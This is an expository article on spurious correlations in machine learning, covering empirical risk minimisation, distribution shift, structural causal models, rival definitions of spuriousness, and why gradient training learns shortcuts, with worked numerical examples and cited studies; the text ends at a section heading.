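# Spurious correlations, brittle prediction and causal structure in machine learning

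## Background: learning from passive data and what a causal model adds

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association between an input and the prediction target that holds in the training data but may not hold under the changes that matter once the model is in use, though researchers differ on the exact definition. For example, a classifier may learn to recognise cows by the pasture behind them and then fail on a cow on a beach. Such failures affect both simple regressions and large neural networks. Some researchers attribute them to models learning which things occur together rather than which things cause which. On this view, a model that represents cause and effect would keep working when conditions change and would handle combinations of conditions that were absent from its training data. Stating this argument precisely requires some statistical learning theory and some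 causal modelling.

### Learning by minimising average error

In supervised learning a program receives examples, each a pair of an input x (say, the pixels of a scan) and a target y (the diagnosis), and chooses a function f that predicts y from x. Vapnik (1991), in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, described the setting with three parts. A generator produces inputs independently from a fixed but unknown distribution P(x). A supervisor attaches a target to each input according to P(y | x), the probability of y given x, which is also fixed and unknown. A learning machine then picks one function from the set it can implement. A loss ℓ scores each prediction, for instance 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, and the risk of f is its expected loss:

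R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Nobody can compute the risk, because nobody knows P. What the learner can compute is the average loss on the n examples in hand:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the f with the lowest R̂. Least-squares regression is one example, and standard neural network training is another, with a far larger set of functions.

Low error on old examples need not mean low error on new ones, and much of learning theory concerns when it does. For classification, Vapnik gives a bound that holds for every function in the set at once, with probability at least 1 − η:

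R(f) < R̂(f) + √( (h(ln(2n/h) + 1) − ln η) / n )

Here h measures how flexible the set of functions is. It is the largest number of points that functions in the set can label in every possible way. Linear rules on nine inputs have h = 10. For these rules, with η = 0.05, the square root is about 0.09 for 10,000 examples and about 0.012 for a million. With a million examples, the true error rate is therefore at most a little over one percentage point above the training error. The bound holds for any P, as long as the new examples come from the same P as the old ones.

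Statisticians call such examples independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Researchers usually meet this condition by pooling their data, shuffling it, and setting part of it aside as a test set. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a standard benchmark of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of the benchmark mixed them so that the training and test sets had similar shares of each. Mixing made the two distributions more alike, but it also discarded the record of how digits vary from writer to writer. When a model is used outside the benchmark, nobody shuffles the new data with the training data. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) repeats a well-known description of the i.i.d. assumption as "the big lie in machine learning".

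### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution P that a model trained on and the distribution Q on which people use it. Its effect on the guarantee is easiest to see if one splits the risk under Q into three terms:

R(f; Q) = R̂(f) + (R(f; P) − R̂(f)) + (R(f; Q) − R(f; P))

Training makes the first term small, and classical theory bounds the second. Neither addresses the third, and more data from P does not help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, notes that even very broad training data, which often improves transfer, does not exactly match the target distribution.

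Distribution shifts differ in which part of the joint distribution P(x, y) changes. Under covariate shift, the frequency of the inputs changes while P(y | x) stays the same. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines label shift as a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays constant. Under concept shift, P(y | x) itself changes. Label shift can also change P(y | x) and so make a trained model's predictions wrong. Suppose that in winter 20% of a clinic's patients have flu, that 80% of patients with flu have a fever, and that 10% of the others do. A patient with a fever then has flu with probability 0.16/0.24, or two thirds. In summer only 2% of patients have flu, so the probability falls to 0.016/0.114, or about 14%. Flu causes fever as often as before, but a model trained in winter would still predict two thirds.

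The third term can grow very large while the other two stay near zero. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an object's shape determined its label, and its colour matched the label with probability p in training but only 1 − p in the shifted test. At p = 0.98, a model trained by ERM reached about 99% accuracy in training and 14% in the test. A predictor using only shape stayed near 85% in both. A complete reversal of the colour cue is a harsher shift than most models will encounter, but the drop in accuracy could not have been predicted from the training accuracy alone.

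### Structural causal models

A structural causal model describes how data come about, where a statistical model describes only how they are distributed. It is a directed graph of variables in which each variable is a function of its direct causes, known as its parents, and of independent noise:

Vᵢ := fᵢ(parents of Vᵢ, Uᵢ)

The noise terms Uᵢ are independent of one another, and the arrows form no cycles. A variable's mechanism is the rule that produces it from its parents. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) introduces such a model as a short program that generates a population. Its toy population has three yes-or-no variables: regular exercise (E), overweight (W) and heart disease (H).

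- E := 1 with probability 1/2, otherwise 0.
- W := 0 if E = 1; otherwise 1 with probability 1/3.
- H := 0 if E = 1; otherwise 1 with probability 1/3, by a separate draw.

The graph is W ← E → H. Exercise prevents both conditions, and neither condition affects the other.

Because each variable depends only on its parents and its own noise, the joint distribution is a product with one factor per mechanism:

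P(v₁, …, vₙ) = Πᵢ P(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ)

For the toy population, this is P(e, w, h) = P(e) P(w | e) P(h | e). The joint distribution also equals other products, such as P(h) P(w | h) P(e | w, h). But only the first kind has factors that correspond to mechanisms, as Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*. If exercise became more common, only P(e) would change in the first product, while all three factors would change in the second.

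An intervention, written do(W = 1), sets a variable from outside. In the program it replaces the line for W with "W := 1" and leaves the other lines alone; in the graph it deletes the arrow into W; in the product it removes the factor P(w | e). What remains is

P(e, h | do(W = 1)) = P(e) P(h | e)

and the same recipe works for any model: strike out the factor of every variable that the intervention sets, and keep the rest. A milder intervention swaps a factor for a different one instead of removing it.

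A causal model specifies a family of distributions, one for each intervention, whereas a statistical model specifies only one. This matters for distribution shift because many shifts are unannounced interventions. A new camera changes the mechanism that turns a scene into pixels, and a new admissions policy changes the mechanism that selects patients for a ward. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) treats shifts this way but notes that some do not fit naturally, including selection bias in how examples enter the data and changes in the set of variables itself.

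### Seeing and doing

In the toy population, P(H | W = 1) is 1/3, but P(H | do(W = 1)) is 1/6. Half the population does not exercise, and a third of that half has heart disease. Nobody who exercises has it, so the overall rate is 1/6. Anyone observed to be overweight must be a non-exerciser, so their probability of heart disease is 1/3. If an outside force made everybody overweight, half of them would still exercise and the mechanism for H would not change, so the rate of heart disease would still be 1/6.

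P(H = 1 | W = 1) = 1/3, but P(H = 1 | do(W = 1)) = 1/6

The gap comes from exercise, which is a confounder, meaning a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. For an insurer who only wants to predict risk, weight works well as long as the population stays the same. ERM on weight alone would learn a risk of 1/3 for overweight people and 2/15 for the rest. But if a drug changed people's weight regardless of exercise, the risk in both groups would move towards 1/6, and the learned rule would be wrong for both.

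Whether observing a variable and intervening on it give different results depends on the causal graph. Hardt and Recht also describe a population in which weight affects exercise. Only overweight people ever exercise, and half of them do. The heart disease rate is 1/6 both among the people who are overweight and in the whole population if everyone is made overweight. The intervention therefore lowers the population's rate from 5/18 to 1/6.

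### What passive data leave out

Most training data are observational: somebody recorded what happened without setting anything. They are also partial, and in more than one way.

Passive data may lack a relevant variable. Suppose a survey of the first toy population recorded weight and heart disease but not exercise. Of every 18 people, one would have both conditions, two would be overweight only, two would have heart disease only, and 13 would have neither. These figures also fit a different model exactly, one where a sixth of people are overweight for unrelated reasons and being overweight raises the risk of heart disease from 2/15 to 1/3. That model puts P(H = 1 | do(W = 1)) at 1/3, twice the correct value, and no amount of data on weight and heart disease alone can distinguish it from the correct model. In medicine, hormone replacement therapy seemed to reduce cardiovascular disease until,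 as Hardt and Recht recount, researchers identified socioeconomic status as a confounder and the apparent benefit disappeared.

A survey that did record exercise would run into another gap. When the data include every parent of W, one can in principle calculate the effect of an intervention from passive data alone, by what Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, call the adjustment formula:

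P(h | do(w)) = Σₑ P(h | w, e) P(e)

The formula averages the rate of heart disease among overweight people who exercise and the rate among those who do not, weighted by how common exercise is in the population. But the toy population contains no overweight people who exercise, so the first rate cannot be estimated, and more data from the same population would not help. The causal model gives an answer only because its rule for H does not include W, which its designer knew but could not have learned from the data.

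Unsampled conditions are common outside toy examples. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of FourCastNet, a neural weather model, on records from 1979 to 2015, removing all Category 3 to 5 cyclones from some of the training sets. They then tested the models on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Accuracy on global weather hardly differed between versions, but the model trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. They also report that training on strong storms in one region showed promise for forecasting them in another.

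Two studies from October 2026 qualify that result. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, a newer learned model, predicted storm positions better than the leading European physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones from 2025, though it still underestimated peak winds. Its training data included strong cyclones, so the study did not test it on unseen intensities. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) comes closer to such a test, reporting that a generative model trained without the most severe rainstorms still produced storms in the withheld range. Generating a plausible storm is a different task from forecasting a particular one, but learned models do not always fail on conditions missing from their training data.

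Finally, the data may not include an experiment that would establish the causal effect. A randomised trial assigns a treatment at random, which removes every arrow into the treatment in the causal diagram, so observing the treatment and imposing it give the same distribution of outcomes. Such trials are often impossible. Pearl and colleagues mention wildfires, where researchers cannot randomise the weather, and television violence, where they could hardly control how much each child watches. Even in drug trials, some participants drop out or fail to take the drug.

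### The argument in three premises

The case for causal structure in machine learning combines three claims.

1. **Training on passive, partial data favours spurious correlations.** ERM favours any pattern that lowers average error on the training data, whether or not the pattern will last. Arjovsky and colleagues conclude that it leads models to absorb all the correlations in their training data.
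2. **Causal structure would make predictions hold under shift and in new combinations.** Schölkopf and colleagues expect most changes of setting to alter only a few mechanisms. A model that represented each mechanism separately could keep the others, and could recombine them for a setting from which it had no training examples at all, an ability known as zero-shot generalisation.
3. **That structure is hard to learn from data.** Different causal graphs can fit the same passive data equally well, as the two accounts of weight and heart disease do. When the inputs are raw pixels or text, the learner must also work out what the variables are.

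## What makes a correlation spurious

Whether training favours spurious correlations depends on which correlations count as spurious. Researchers use several definitions, and these conflict even in ordinary cases such as diagnosing a disease from its symptoms. Researchers agree more about how unreliable associations arise.

### Four sources of unreliable associations

One source is chance. With many variables and few examples, some inputs will match the target by luck. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) illustrates this with simulated data sets of 60 observations, one with 800 variables and one with 6,400, where the first variable is independent of all the rest. The strongest correlation between the first variable and any other is typically about 0.41 in the smaller set and 0.47 in the larger. More data from the same distribution shrink such correlations, and a held-out test set exposes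 them. Neither remedy works for the other three sources, because they produce associations that exist in the distribution itself.

A confounder is another source of spurious correlation. The phase of the moon affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Bell and Wang (2026) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that tides and night light therefore correlate, although neither affects the other.

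The way data is selected can create a correlation between two otherwise unrelated things. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) mentions search engines that return positive reviews for famous films. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, for famous and obscure films alike, but a search engine hides half of the negative reviews of famous films. Of every 100 reviews of famous films, 50 positive and 25 negative ones remain, so two thirds of those collected are positive, compared with half for obscure films.

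Finally, an input may be an effect of the target. *Unmasking biases and navigating pitfalls in the ophthalmic artificial intelligence lifecycle*, a review of medical AI, mentions a model that used antibiotic prescriptions to predict sepsis. Doctors prescribe antibiotics because they suspect sepsis, so the correlation is strong. But it appears only after a doctor has noticed the problem, so a model meant to give early warning could not use it. The review's other example is a model that predicted death from a hospital chaplain's blessing, though the patient's decline probably explains both the blessing and the death.

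*Label leakage unmasked* uses the term label leakage for predictors that derive from the target or are causally downstream of it. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* also counts sampling bias as leakage, because both involve spurious correlations and lead researchers to overestimate a model's performance.

### Rival definitions

In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal correlation that arises from coincidence or a third variable. Bell and Wang found that machine learning researchers seldom use this definition. Of the 287 papers they examined, 12 used a causal definition. Others treated a correlation as spurious if it does not generalise to new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), causes harm when used (80), or would not be used by a human (53). Some papers applied more than one of these criteria.

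Formal definitions of spuriousness differ. *Probing the Probes* (2025) calls a feature spurious if it predicts a concept without being causally necessary for it. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines spurious features as those whose distribution given the label differs between training and test. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, calls a correlation spurious if it links the target to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task.

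The broadest definition is in *UNMASK* (2026), where an attribute is spurious if knowing it changes the probability of any label. This works as a first filter, because the method then tests which of these attributes a text classifier relies on, but it is too broad as a definition. The word "amazing" in a restaurant review would be spurious, and so would "pizza" if reviewers happened to like pizza. Eisenstein (2022) argues in *Informativeness and Invariance* that these two correlations differ, because it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza but hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism.

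### Hard cases

If a correlation is spurious whenever changing the input would leave the target unchanged, then every symptom is spuriously correlated with its disease. Giving someone a fever, for example, does not give them flu. Yet diagnosis normally relies on symptoms. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical diagnostic task as anti-causal, because the model has to infer a cause from its effect. A heart disease alters the electrocardiogram, for instance, and the model has to infer the disease from it. The causal definition could be widened to accept effects of the target as well as causes, but then the antibiotic prescription would also count as non-spurious.

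Whether a correlation counts as spurious under a stability test depends on what has to be stable. In the earlier flu example, flu causes fever as often in summer as in winter, so fever passes the test in *Large Learning Rates*. But fever is much weaker evidence of flu in summer, so it fails the test of Arjovsky and colleagues, who require the best prediction from an input to be the same in every environment.

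Even a genuine cause can make a predictor unstable. A high body mass index (BMI) contributes to left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, and also affects the ECG, so the relationship between ECG readings and the disease depends on how common high BMI is among the patients. Blaas and colleagues simulated this with a yes-or-no variable standing in for BMI, which was "yes" for 40% of the training population. When that share rose above 80%, a predictor that used only the simulated ECG did worse than guessing, while one that also used the variable was unaffected by the shift. This was an extreme case, in which a high reading indicated disease in one group and health in the other; with milder settings, the shift made almost no difference. But when the variable was linked to the disease only through a confounder, including it could make the predictor less robust,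 so whether a model should use BMI depends on the causal graph.

The moon affects both the brightness of the night and the tides, so the two are correlated. The correlation is spurious in the statistical sense because brightness does not move the sea. Bell and Wang note that a model could still predict tides from brightness reasonably well, because the moon will go on affecting both. However, the relation is stable only under some changes, and a street lamp beside the light sensor would break it.

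The blog post *Do predictive models need to be causal?* gives a more everyday example, in which a hangover this weekend predicts drinking next weekend, although the hangover itself probably discourages drinking. The prediction works because people who drink one weekend tend to drink the next. The hangover doesn't cause the later drinking, but lasting causes connect the two.

The same post discusses a well-known benchmark for telling edible from poisonous mushrooms. Its examples are North American species from two genera, Lepiota and Agaricus. Standard methods predict their edibility very well from gill colour and other visible features. But such a model would classify some death caps as edible if it were applied to other genera.

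Gill colour does not make a mushroom poisonous. The post suggests that the correlation comes from shared ancestry. If the first species to gain or lose a toxin happened to have a certain appearance, its descendants would tend to inherit both traits, which makes the ancestor a kind of confounder. Whatever its origin, the correlation is dependable for a random sample of mushrooms from the same two genera, but relying on it for mushrooms in general is dangerous. Asking whether a human would use the correlation does not expose this problem, because people also go by appearance and, as the post notes, do badly with unfamiliar kinds. Judging whether the correlation is spurious by the harm it causes works only if one knows which mushrooms people will pick.

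Whether a feature is relevant depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts* considers photographs of birds against land or water. The background is spurious if the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds by their bodies. If the task is instead to sort the same photographs by habitat, the background is relevant and the correlation with the bird's body becomes spurious.

Harm and instability do not always go together. Much online abuse targets minority groups, so comments that mention these groups are more likely to be abusive. Bell and Wang describe this correlation as true and stable, but a filter that relies on it will also remove innocent comments that mention the same groups. In a popular set of celebrity photographs, 95% of the people with blond hair are women. Researchers treat this correlation as spurious because gender is a sensitive attribute, but Bell and Wang doubt that a hair-colour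 classifier that used it would do significant harm.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D’Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from human judgement and make it precise. For them, informally, a spurious correlation is a model's dependence on some aspect of the input that an analyst thinks should not matter. An example is a sentiment classifier whose output changes when somebody changes the gender of a sentence's subject. Let Z be the aspect in question, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

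f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

with probability one. The condition concerns the model and not the data. A correlation between Z and the target may exist without the model using it.

Eisenstein's analysis of restaurant reviews shows that a word can correlate with sentiment without affecting it. His toy reviews have the form "the pizza was delicious", where the verb and adjective alone determine the sentiment. Suppose 40% of reviews praise pizza, 40% criticise sushi, 10% criticise pizza and 10% praise sushi. A review of pizza is then positive with probability 0.8. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the correct label, so it shouldn't change a good classifier's prediction either. In a town with the opposite tastes, the probability would be 0.2, and a classifier that had learned from the first set of reviews to rely on the word "pizza" would do badly.

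A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. Suppose half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negation, as in "wasn't disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". Neither the verb nor the adjective then predicts the sentiment on its own, yet changing either one reverses it. A test for correlations between single words and labels would miss both.

Joshi and colleagues use two probabilities to separate words that a model should ignore from words that it should use with care:

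- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature, in examples that have both the feature and the label.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in examples that have neither.

The title "Titanic" in a film review normally scores zero on both necessity and sufficiency, so a sentiment classifier should be invariant to it. The word "not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a model will make mistakes if it ignores the word or if it predicts a negative review whenever the word appears. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. They acknowledge that, taken strictly, this definition may make every feature of language spurious, since context can always change a word's effect. Even "Titanic" affects the sentiment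 of a review that says another film is as good as *Titanic*.

Deciding what Z is therefore requires knowledge of the subject matter, and Eisenstein argues that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without it. Checking for invariance can also be difficult. An analyst can swap a name in a sentence and rerun the model, but usually cannot retake an existing medical image under different lighting.

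Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, consider a model that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. Room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops all affected the photographs. Wang and Veitch call a factor spurious if it is a cause of the input but not of the target, and is still associated with the target. For example, staff might be more likely to leave the light on for patients with poor eyesight. Lighting would then help to predict the disease, but only in clinics where staff did this.

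### A worked example with two inputs

The simplest model in which these issues arise has one cause and one effect of the target. It comes from Arjovsky and colleagues, here with specific numbers:

- X₁ := noise with variance 4
- Y := X₁ + noise with variance 4
- X₂ := Y + noise with variance 1

All the noise terms are independent and have mean zero. X₁ could represent exposure to a toxin, Y the severity of the resulting illness, and X₂ the result of a blood test for the illness. The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂.

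X₁ gives an estimate of Y whose error has variance 4, and X₂ measures Y with an error of variance 1. The best predictor weights each by the inverse of its error variance, 1/4 and 1. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8:

Ŷ = 0.2 X₁ + 0.8 X₂

If N is the noise in Y and M is the noise in X₂, the prediction error is 0.2 N − 0.8 M, so the mean squared error is 0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.8. The causal predictor, Ŷ = X₁, has error N and a mean squared error of 4. With enough data, linear regression on both inputs will produce the first predictor, because its mean squared error is one fifth as large.

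Now suppose the laboratory mixes up its samples, and each patient receives a stranger's blood test. X₂ still has a variance of 9, but it has lost its link to Y. The first predictor's error becomes 0.8 X₁ + N − 0.8 X₂, and its mean squared error is

0.64 × 4 + 4 + 0.64 × 9 = 12.32

Predicting zero for everybody would give only 8. The causal predictor's error is still 4.

Other changes to the model lead to different results:

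| Change after training | Error of 0.2 X₁ + 0.8 X₂ | Error of X₁ alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 4 |
| X₂ loses its link to Y but keeps its variance | 12.32 | 4 |
| The variance of X₁ triples | 0.8 | 4 |
| X₁ stops affecting Y | 0.96 | 8 |

If exposure to the toxin becomes more variable, both predictors work as well as before, and X₂ remains the more useful input. If people become immune to the toxin, the causal predictor's error doubles, while the error of the predictor that relies mostly on the blood test barely increases. In that case, the correlation between X₁ and Y does not last, even though X₁ was a true cause of Y.

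X₂ is a real effect of Y and an excellent predictor of it in three of the four rows. Its correlation with Y is spurious only relative to a set of shifts that includes laboratory mix-ups, and even then the first predictor would still be more accurate if the disturbance were small enough. Arjovsky and colleagues specify a set that includes any change to how X₁ and X₂ come about, even one that fixes X₂ at a million, and lets the noise in Y vary within a finite range. The set excludes any change in the average value of Y given its direct causes, and so rules out immunity to the toxin by assumption. Only the causal predictor has bounded error across this set.

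Bell and Wang found that papers rarely specify which new distributions a correlation should hold under. If it had to hold under all of them, every correlation would be spurious, because every correlation fails under some distribution.

The choice also affects measurements of how much a model relies on a spurious correlation. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When two sentences share most of their words, the second often does follow from the first, so the researchers tested the model on such pairs where it does not. The model was right on 94% of these pairs from the benchmark it had trained on, but on only 56% of those from HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on shared words. HANS also contains grammatical constructions that are rare in the training data, so unfamiliar grammar may explain some of the gap.

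## Why training favours shortcuts

Training can produce shortcuts in two kinds of task. In some, the spurious feature carries information about the target that the stable features lack, so the most accurate predictor for the training distribution uses it. In others, a stable feature determines the target and the spurious feature adds no information, yet trained models rely on the spurious feature anyway.

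A spurious feature Z is redundant given the stable features S if P(y | s, z) = P(y | s) in the training distribution, and informative otherwise. More data from this distribution cannot stop a model from relying on Z if Z is informative. If Z is redundant, more data or changes to the training procedure can help.

### When the spurious feature adds information

In the earlier toxin example, adding the blood test to the exposure data cut the mean squared error from 4 to 0.8. Colored MNIST, a test that Arjovsky and colleagues designed, has the same structure. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape predicts the label with at most 75% accuracy. Each image is also red or green. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, or 85% on average if the two are equally large.

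When shape and colour point to different labels, colour is more likely to be right. The probability that colour is right and shape is wrong is 0.85 × 0.25, or about 0.21, while the probability that shape is right and colour is wrong is 0.15 × 0.75, or about 0.11. The most accurate classifier for the pooled data therefore always follows colour. This classifier would be right on only 10% of the images in the test environment, because colour agrees with the label on only that share of them.

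In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) trained a network on the pooled data by empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It reached 91.1% accuracy on the training data but 23.7% on the test data, where a network given only greyscale images reached 73.0%. Because 91.1% is higher than a network could reach using only colour and shape, the first network must also have memorised some individual training images.

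More images from the same two environments would only bring the network closer to the classifier that follows colour. A learner also cannot tell from the pooled data that colour is the unreliable cue, because the same frequencies would arise if colour were stable and the link between shape and label were about to reverse. It needs other information to choose shape, such as a comparison between the two environments (the idea behind invariant risk minimisation) or a person's knowledge that colour is irrelevant.

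### When a stable feature already determines the label

In the photographs of landbirds and waterbirds mentioned earlier, the bird's body determines the label whatever the background. The best predictor for the training distribution therefore uses only the body, and it remains the best if the backgrounds change. But standard training produces networks that depend on the background.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, reproduced this failure in a very simple simulation:

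- The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability.
- The spurious feature z equals y with probability 0.9 in training and 0.1 in the test.
- The input x has 300 entries: 10z, then y itself, then 298 independent noise values with mean 0 and variance 1.

The second entry of x is the label, so a linear model f(x) = w · x that put all its weight on that entry would classify every example correctly. Puli and colleagues trained such a model by gradient descent on 1,000 examples, using the standard log loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))). It classified 100% of the training examples correctly but under 40% of the test examples, and its test accuracy was still no better than chance after 50,000 passes through the data. The final training loss was about 10⁻⁹, so the test errors were not due to a failure to minimise the training loss.

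A counterexample is an example whose spurious feature z disagrees with its label y. The model was right on about 90% of new examples where z agreed with y, but on only about 30% of new counterexamples. It had fitted the roughly 100 counterexamples in the training set using their noise values, which don't help on new data. Puli and colleagues saw similar shortcuts with neural networks, and when they penalised large weights.

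### Why the max-margin solution uses noise

Many weight vectors fit the 1,000 examples perfectly, and gradient descent approaches one that uses the shortcut. The margin of an example is y f(x), which is positive if the prediction is right and grows with the model's confidence in the correct label. Log loss falls as margins grow but never reaches zero, so on data that a linear model can classify perfectly, gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights. Their direction approaches that of the max-margin solution, the weight vector with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

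By this standard the spurious feature is better than the stable one, because it is ten times larger and so needs only a tenth of the weight. A model that relies on it misclassifies the counterexamples, but can correct those errors by putting a little weight on noise. For example, suppose only one of the 1,000 examples is a counterexample.

- **Stable feature alone.** A weight of 1 on the second entry gives every example a margin of 1. The sum of squares is 1.
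- **Spurious feature plus noise.** A weight of 0.16 on the first entry gives 999 examples a margin of 1.6 and the counterexample a margin of −1.6. Weights on the noise entries, in proportion to the counterexample's own noise values, can raise its margin by 2.6. Their sum of squares is about 2.6²/298, or 0.023. They also move the other 999 margins at random, typically by 0.15, but those margins have 0.6 to spare. The total sum of squares is 0.026 + 0.023, or about 0.05.

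The max-margin solution has the smallest sum of squared weights, so its weight on the stable feature cannot exceed √0.05, or about 0.22. A model can memorise an example with noise weights of this kind because they raise that example's margin in proportion to the number of noise entries, but change the other margins only in proportion to the square root of that number.

Puli and colleagues proved a general version, which holds when counterexamples make up less than a tenth of the n training examples, x has enough entries relative to the number of counterexamples, and the spurious feature is large enough. Then, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the max-margin solution depends more on the spurious feature than on the stable one, and its accuracy on new counterexamples is at most 50%.

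Several earlier explanations of shortcuts relied on models with more weights than training examples. This one also applies to models with fewer weights than examples, such as the simulated model, which had 300 weights for 1,000 examples. However, it relies on the model memorising the counterexamples. If the data set grew while the number of noise entries stayed at 298, there would eventually be too many counterexamples to memorise, and the model could fit the data only by using the stable feature.

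### Geometric and statistical skews

Without the noise entries, the max-margin solution would ignore the spurious feature. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, consider a data set with only two inputs, a stable feature equal to y and a spurious one equal to B or −B. As long as the data include at least one counterexample and one ordinary example, the two weights must satisfy

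w₁ + B w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − B w₂ ≥ 1

Adding the two conditions gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the smallest solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, however strong the spurious correlation is. Nagarajan and colleagues found two reasons why real training does not produce this result.

One reason training favours shortcuts is what Nagarajan and colleagues call geometric skew. In real images, the stable feature is a pattern across many inputs, and fitting more examples with it takes larger weights. The researchers measured this growth on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs. Few examples contradict the spurious feature, so the stable inputs can fit those with much smaller weights than they would need for the whole data set. A model can therefore fit the data with smaller weights if it classifies most examples by the spurious feature and uses the stable inputs only for the rest.

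Let r be the size of the weights needed for the counterexamples alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. If the spurious feature is 1 or −1, its weight in the max-margin solution satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1

If r = 0.04, the weight on the spurious feature is at least 0.6, so reversing that feature lowers an ordinary example's margin by at least 1.2. An example that had a margin of 1 is then misclassified. If r = 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11, so the same reversal lowers the margin by at most 0.22 and that example is still classified correctly.

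The same reasoning helps explain some odder failures. In one experiment, most photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, but tint was uncorrelated with the label. A network's accuracy still dropped by roughly 20% or more when all the test photographs were green. Nagarajan and colleagues trace the drop to an imperceptible correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels.

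Statistical skew arises because training stops after a finite time. In the data set with two inputs, let p be the share of examples where the spurious feature agrees with the label. The first gradient step moves the spurious weight in proportion to 2p − 1. Later steps slowly undo this, but the gradients shrink as the loss falls. After training for a time t, the contribution of the spurious feature relative to that of the stable one is at most of the order of

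ln(p / (1 − p)) / ln t

and a similar lower bound also falls only as 1/ln t. To halve such a ratio, ln t has to double. If the ratio has some value after 1,000 steps, halving it takes about a million.

To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues made a data set with two versions of every image, one in which the spurious feature agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Duplicating images doesn't change the max-margin solution, but neural networks trained on the unbalanced data relied more on the spurious feature than those trained on the balanced data.

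### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

The two features in these linear examples are equally simple, but in practice the spurious feature is often the simpler one. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones, which is known as simplicity bias. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) tracked a network's outputs as it trained on the bird photographs and found that its response to the background settled much sooner than its response to the bird.

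Fazla and Hashemi also derive a condition for this order, using a theory of very wide networks, which behave approximately like linear models. Let α be the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the spurious and stable features. The network learns the spurious feature first if

β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

The spurious feature has to be 1.25 times as strong as the stable one when agreement is 90%, and five times as strong when agreement is 60%.

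Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes only early training and does not explain why a network fails to learn a more predictive feature later. Gradient starvation is one proposed explanation. Under log loss, each example affects the weights in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is its margin. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once a network uses one feature to classify an example correctly and confidently, the example has almost no further effect on the weights, so the network learns little from the example's other features.

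Pezeshki and colleagues define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first would lower the fully trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in very wide networks when two features of unequal strength occur in the same examples. They also demonstrate it with two interlocking crescents of points. When the crescents overlapped slightly horizontally, a network learned a curved boundary between them. When the researchers moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network learned a nearly vertical boundary that ran very close to the points and ignored their height. Longer training, other optimisers and common forms of regularisation did not restore the curve.

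Researchers disagree about how much gradient starvation explains. Puli and colleagues show that their simulation violates an assumption of the theory. The remedy Pezeshki and colleagues derived from the theory still works in that simulation, which Puli and colleagues attribute to the remedy's effect on margins.

### A linear shortcut beside an XOR signal

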